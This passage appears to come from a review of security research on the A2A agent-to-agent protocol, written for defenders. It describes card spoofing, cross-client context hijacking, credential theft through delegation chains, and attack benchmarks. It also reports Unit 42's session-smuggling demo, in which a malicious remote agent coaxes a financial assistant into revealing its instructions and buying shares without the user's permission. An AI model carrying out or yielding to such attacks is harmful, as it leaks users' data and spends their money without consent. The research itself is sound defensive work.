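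Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite looks best on the real cards, where 23 of its 25 flags were correct, but it missed almost a third of the altered cards. A company that tested its filter only on cards from today's web could choose this model and be poorly protected once serious attackers arrived.

Even GPT-5.5's 97.0% probably overstates how well it would do against an attacker who can rewrite a card until it passes. The researchers fixed the test cards in advance and left attackers who change their cards over time to future work. They also measured only whether a judge noticed the attack, not whether the attack would have succeeded against a working client agent.

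SECCARD lets the deployer decide whether to block flagged cards or send them to a person for review. A company that works with a dozen known partners can instead enter their agents' addresses and keys by hand and ignore all other cards, which is simpler but gives up automatic discovery of new agents.

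## Attacks by agents that follow the rules

An attacker with a valid login may not need to break any of A2A's rules. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that remain possible when all agents follow both the requirements and the recommendations of version 1.0 and turn on every optional safeguard, such as signed cards. An attack that works under those conditions is hard to blame on careless implementation.

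Earlier studies had not examined the specification this way. Habler and colleagues had reasoned about threats without a formal model, and Anbiaee and colleagues (2026) had used published literature to compare A2A with three other agent protocols, MCP, Agora and ANP.

### Turning the specification into a map

The A2ABreak method converts the specification's prose into a finite-state machine, which maps the states an interaction can be in and the steps between them, such as a task changing from "submitted" to "working".

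1. A language model reads the specification twice, once for its data structures and once for its rules. After checks against the original text, this gives 929 statements.
2. Only 283 of the statements describe a state or a change of state. They produce a rough map with 38 states and 245 transitions, which shrinks to 37 states and 76 transitions once the software has merged duplicates.
3. A model searches the map for missing protections, such as a sensitive step with no permission check. The researchers ran this search five times.
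4. A second pass tries to refute each proposed attack by checking whether every step is possible, whether any rule prevents it, and whether the missing protection appears elsewhere in the specification.
5. Three of the researchers review what remains.

One complete run cost about $41 in model fees. The map seems to matter. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification's text, it proposed nine attacks in two runs, and none passed the same checks. In most cases a rule already prohibited the attack.

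### The eleven findings

| Stage | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody verifies the skills an agent claims |
| Discovery | A valid card signature may come from an untrusted key |
| Starting a task | One client can enter another client's context |
| Carrying out a task | A stream of updates can continue after a client loses access |
| Carrying out a task | Results sent in pieces lack an integrity check |
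| Carrying out a task | A task can change between the permission check and the action |
| Carrying out a task | Agents send updates to webhook addresses without verifying them |
| Interruption | An approval can give an agent more authority than intended |
| Interruption | The original user's identity disappears along a delegation chain |
| Interruption | Agents can wait for one another in a circle |
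| Interruption | A paused task has no time limit |

A fully compliant agent refuses webhook addresses inside private networks, so the webhook finding presumably concerns public addresses that the client does not own.

The map also has an authentication stage, but none of the findings fall under it. This somewhat supports the project's decision to reuse existing logins, though the researchers assumed that connections were secure and the software worked correctly.

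### Entering another client's conversation

Suppose a recruiter has spent a week discussing rejected candidates and salary limits with a sourcing agent. The agent keeps this history under a context identifier so that the recruiter doesn't have to repeat it. Another customer of the same agent logs in with valid credentials and sends a message that contains the recruiter's context identifier but no task identifier.

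Version 1.0 lets clients start a new task in an existing context by sending the context identifier without a task identifier. The server must reject a message whose context and task identifiers don't match, but this message has no task identifier to compare. If the server makes no other check, it answers the second customer using the recruiter's history. That customer could ask for the salary limits or add false information that distorts the recruiter's later results.

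To prevent this, Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record which client created each context and reject messages from anyone else unless the owner has agreed to share the conversation.

The attacker first needs a valid context identifier. Some examples in the A2A Project's specification are long, random-looking and impractical to guess, but its rules on contexts don't require such identifiers and allow an agent to accept ones that clients make up. Eon, the data company that described its use of A2A for the Agentic AI Foundation, builds its context identifiers from the names of the application, user and session because it found no proper field for the user's identity. Eon says this works because it owns both ends. If a company used the same format with outsiders, an attacker who knew the application and the user would only have to guess the session part.

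### Whether the specification already forbids this

Section 13.1 requires a permission check on every request, and its permission rules cover operations that access "tasks and other resources". Lotfi and colleagues argue that the rules apply only to task operations, but the text is broader. A stored conversation can reasonably be considered a resource. If so, an answer drawn from someone else's conversation would exceed what the caller may see.

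But section 13.1 also lets each agent's builder define what callers may see. If the builder decides that conversations are private, the section forbids the attack. If the builder's permission model covers only tasks, the server can make the required check and still let the second customer into the conversation. The researchers' claim that no rule prevents the attack is too strong, but they are right that A2A doesn't make contexts private by default.

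People working on A2A interpret the specification in much the same way. In March 2026 the programmer amit-raut reported the same weakness in the project's Python toolkit in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection* and proposed an optional ownership check. amit-raut noted that an attacker might find a context identifier in a log. A contributor to the project replied that the protocol does not reserve a context for one user, and that each agent's developer decides who may use the context.

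Another project member explained in April that the toolkit records who owns a task but does not store anything by context. It passes the context identifier and the caller's identity to the developer's code so the developer can make the check. The same member had just corrected "a few bad patterns" in the project's own sample agents, so other developers have probably made similar mistakes.

### Losing track of who asked

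The other attack the researchers considered most severe involves a chain of agents. For example, a hiring manager's agent might give work to a sourcing agent that an attacker controls, and the sourcing agent might pass part of that work to a background-check agent.

The background-check agent needs access to a records service, so it moves its task to "auth-required". The sourcing agent does the same with its own task, and the request reaches the manager through the manager's agent. A2A identifies only the immediate caller at each step, so the protocol gives the manager no way to check which agent wants the access, how many agents are involved, or whether the request is genuine. Nor does it give the records service a way to check these things when deciding whether to issue a credential. If the credential then travels back through the chain, the sourcing agent can keep a copy and use it again.

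The specification's advice to send credentials directly to the agent that needs them would prevent such copying. For credentials that must pass through the chain, it recommends making them usable only by that agent. Lotfi and colleagues reply that nobody can do this reliably when the request doesn't identify the agent. This is a good objection, although a service outside A2A may identify the agent. For example, an OAuth login page often names the program asking for access.

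The proposed remedy is a signed token that names the original user and each agent in the chain. An "auth-required" request would have to include this information. Any credential issued in response would work only with the intended service and only for an agent holding a particular private key, so a copy would be useless to the sourcing agent.

An agent's builder can address one of the two weaknesses alone, by making the agent's contexts private. Addressing the other requires carrying a user's identity from agent to agent, and if three companies run those agents, all three must use the same format. Responsibility for that weakness therefore lies more with the specification.

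### How far to trust the results

The search produced 17 candidates, and the automated check rejected one. The human reviewers then removed a duplicate and four candidates that existing rules prevented, leaving 11 of 15 distinct candidates, a precision of 73.3%. The automated check had missed all four false findings, so the result depends heavily on the reviewers, who were three of the paper's authors.

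Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. This score combines precision with recall, the share of all real flaws that a method finds. With a precision of 73.3%, F1 reaches 84.6% only if recall is 100%:

2 × 0.733 × 1 / (0.733 + 1) = 0.846

There is no complete list of A2A's flaws to measure recall against. The recall calculation treats the 11 confirmed findings as if they were all the flaws, so a flaw that A2ABreak never proposed cannot count as missed. The precision figure is informative, but the F1 score is weak evidence of how thorough the search was.

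The researchers checked the context attack, the loss of identity, and false skill claims with Alloy and TLA+, tools that search a mathematical description of a system for cases that break a stated rule. In each case the tool found an attack despite A2A's existing protections, and no longer found it when the researchers added their remedy. For false skill claims, they propose that a trusted third party certify an agent's skills.

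This shows that the attacks follow from the researchers' description of A2A, but that description depends on how they read the specification. If they modelled section 13.1 as covering only tasks, the context attack would appear even if that reading was wrong. They did not try the attacks on deployed agents, and they list executable tests of each finding as future work.

### The project's response so far

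Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity problems to the project and proposed remedies. They write that A2A's technical steering committee has responded and is working with them to address the issues in the specification. They don't give the committee's reasoning or a date for any change.

On delegation, the specification's working draft, which AGNTCY quoted in August 2026, leaves each builder to define how to identify and check an approved operation. This doesn't give agents a common way to pass on the user's identity.

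A release of A2A's Java toolkit lets developers add permission checks on tasks for individual users (WildFly, *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!*, 2026). This helps when several customers share a server, but contexts still need a separate check. The software company MuleSoft (2026) still listed 1.0.0 as the protocol version for the A2A connector it released on 2 November, which weakly suggests that no major revision was in use by then.

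### Six attacks on sample systems

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested running versions of the A2A project's official sample systems, adapted for travel, healthcare and finance. It also gave the systems ordinary tasks, because a system that refused every request would otherwise look perfectly secure.

They tried six attacks, each with its own measure of success:

- **Card spoofing:** The client sees one genuine agent card and ten altered versions. The attack succeeds unless the client accepts the genuine card and rejects all the others.
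- **Hidden capabilities:** An agent with an honest-looking card does things that the card doesn't mention. The researchers measure how much worse the whole system performs on ordinary tasks.
- **Endless cycles:** A request makes agents keep passing work to one another. The attack succeeds if the user never gets a final result.
- **Unanswered tasks:** The attacker starts many tasks that stop to ask for more input, then never replies. The attack succeeds if the number of waiting tasks passes a set limit and disrupts the service.
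- **Forged file links:** The attacker sends a link to a file inside the remote agent's private network. Success means that a marker planted there comes back to the attacker.
- **Scripts in results:** A malicious agent returns a document containing code, which runs when the user's browser displays it.

Li and colleagues found the attacks broadly effective, and several succeeded in every trial. They concluded that A2A systems lack strong protocol-level safeguards.

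The attacks don't all support that conclusion equally. Version 1.0 already requires agents to validate file links, so an agent that accepts a forged link breaks a rule. When code in a received document runs, the fault is mainly in the program that displays the document. The unanswered tasks support the conclusion better, since A2ABreak also found that paused tasks have no time limit. But the specification recommends limiting how many requests a client can make, and a fully compliant agent would do so.

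The card test is especially hard because, without a trusted key or address, a client may have no way to tell a genuine card from a slightly altered one. In that case, the client fails for lack of information, and a more capable model might do no better.

Sample systems are also teaching material, and a company may add protections before deploying an agent, so the results are most relevant to developers who copy the samples and change little. *A2ASecBench* used fairly short tasks, according to *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for following an attack through a longer job involving several agents.

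### A remote agent that keeps asking questions

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling, in which a malicious remote agent uses a genuine conversation to influence the client that started it. A2A lets remote agents ask for more input during a task, so the questions themselves don't break the protocol's rules. The attack requires neither another client's context nor a long chain of agents.

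The team built a financial assistant as the client and a malicious research assistant as the remote agent. In the first demonstration, a user looked up an investment portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. The financial assistant's log has 17 entries between the original request and the final answer.

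In the second demonstration, the research assistant returned the requested news but also got the financial assistant to buy ten shares without the user's permission. This version assumed the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had. In both cases, an ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the final summary.

Unit 42 says that the attack reveals no vulnerability in A2A itself and could affect any protocol that supports multi-turn conversations. That seems right for the share purchase, since the developer had given the assistant a tool that could spend money without the user's confirmation. The leak is harder to prevent with a fixed rule, because a research agent may have good reason to ask about a user's investments.

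Neither of A2ABreak's two main remedies would have stopped these attacks. The research assistant was a legitimate participant in the conversation, and the financial assistant knew which agent it was talking to.

The team mainly recommends requiring human approval for sensitive actions, through a part of the application that the language model cannot influence. It also suggests that the client compare each new instruction with the user's original request and end the conversation if the subject drifts. This check might catch an instruction to buy shares during a news search, but it could miss a question that sounds relevant.

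The team demonstrated that the attack is possible but does not report how often it succeeds. It had not seen the attack used outside its own tests.

### Carrying authority along the chain

AGNTCY has the most developed proposal for delegation. Its task-based access control already works for individual tools. An administrator lists the tools an agent may use, such as one that searches email, and can require a person's approval for some of them. The system checks these rules at every call, so a changed rule can apply immediately, even if an old token hasn't expired.

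In AGNTCY's worked example, these checks happen when an agent calls a tool through MCP, because the request includes the tool's name. They cannot yet control a handover through A2A, because A2A messages don't specify a skill.

AGNTCY has sketched a token that would cover much of what Lotfi and colleagues ask for. The example token lists the user, the agents acting for that user, the task, and one permitted action (restarting a payments service). It would expire after a short time. AGNTCY's working group is still defining the format, and AGNTCY also has to connect its approval system to A2A's "auth-required" state.

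OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, can already record in a token that one program is acting for another. A2A's developers would still have to agree on where an agent puts that token and what the next agent must check.

A draft posted with the IETF proposes using transaction tokens, short-lived signed tokens that preserve the original user's identity through a series of calls. They are designed for systems within a single trusted domain, such as one company's services, whereas A2A is meant to connect different companies. A separate draft deals with sharing permission information between organisations. Both drafts are individual proposals, which anyone may submit, and neither is an IETF standard.
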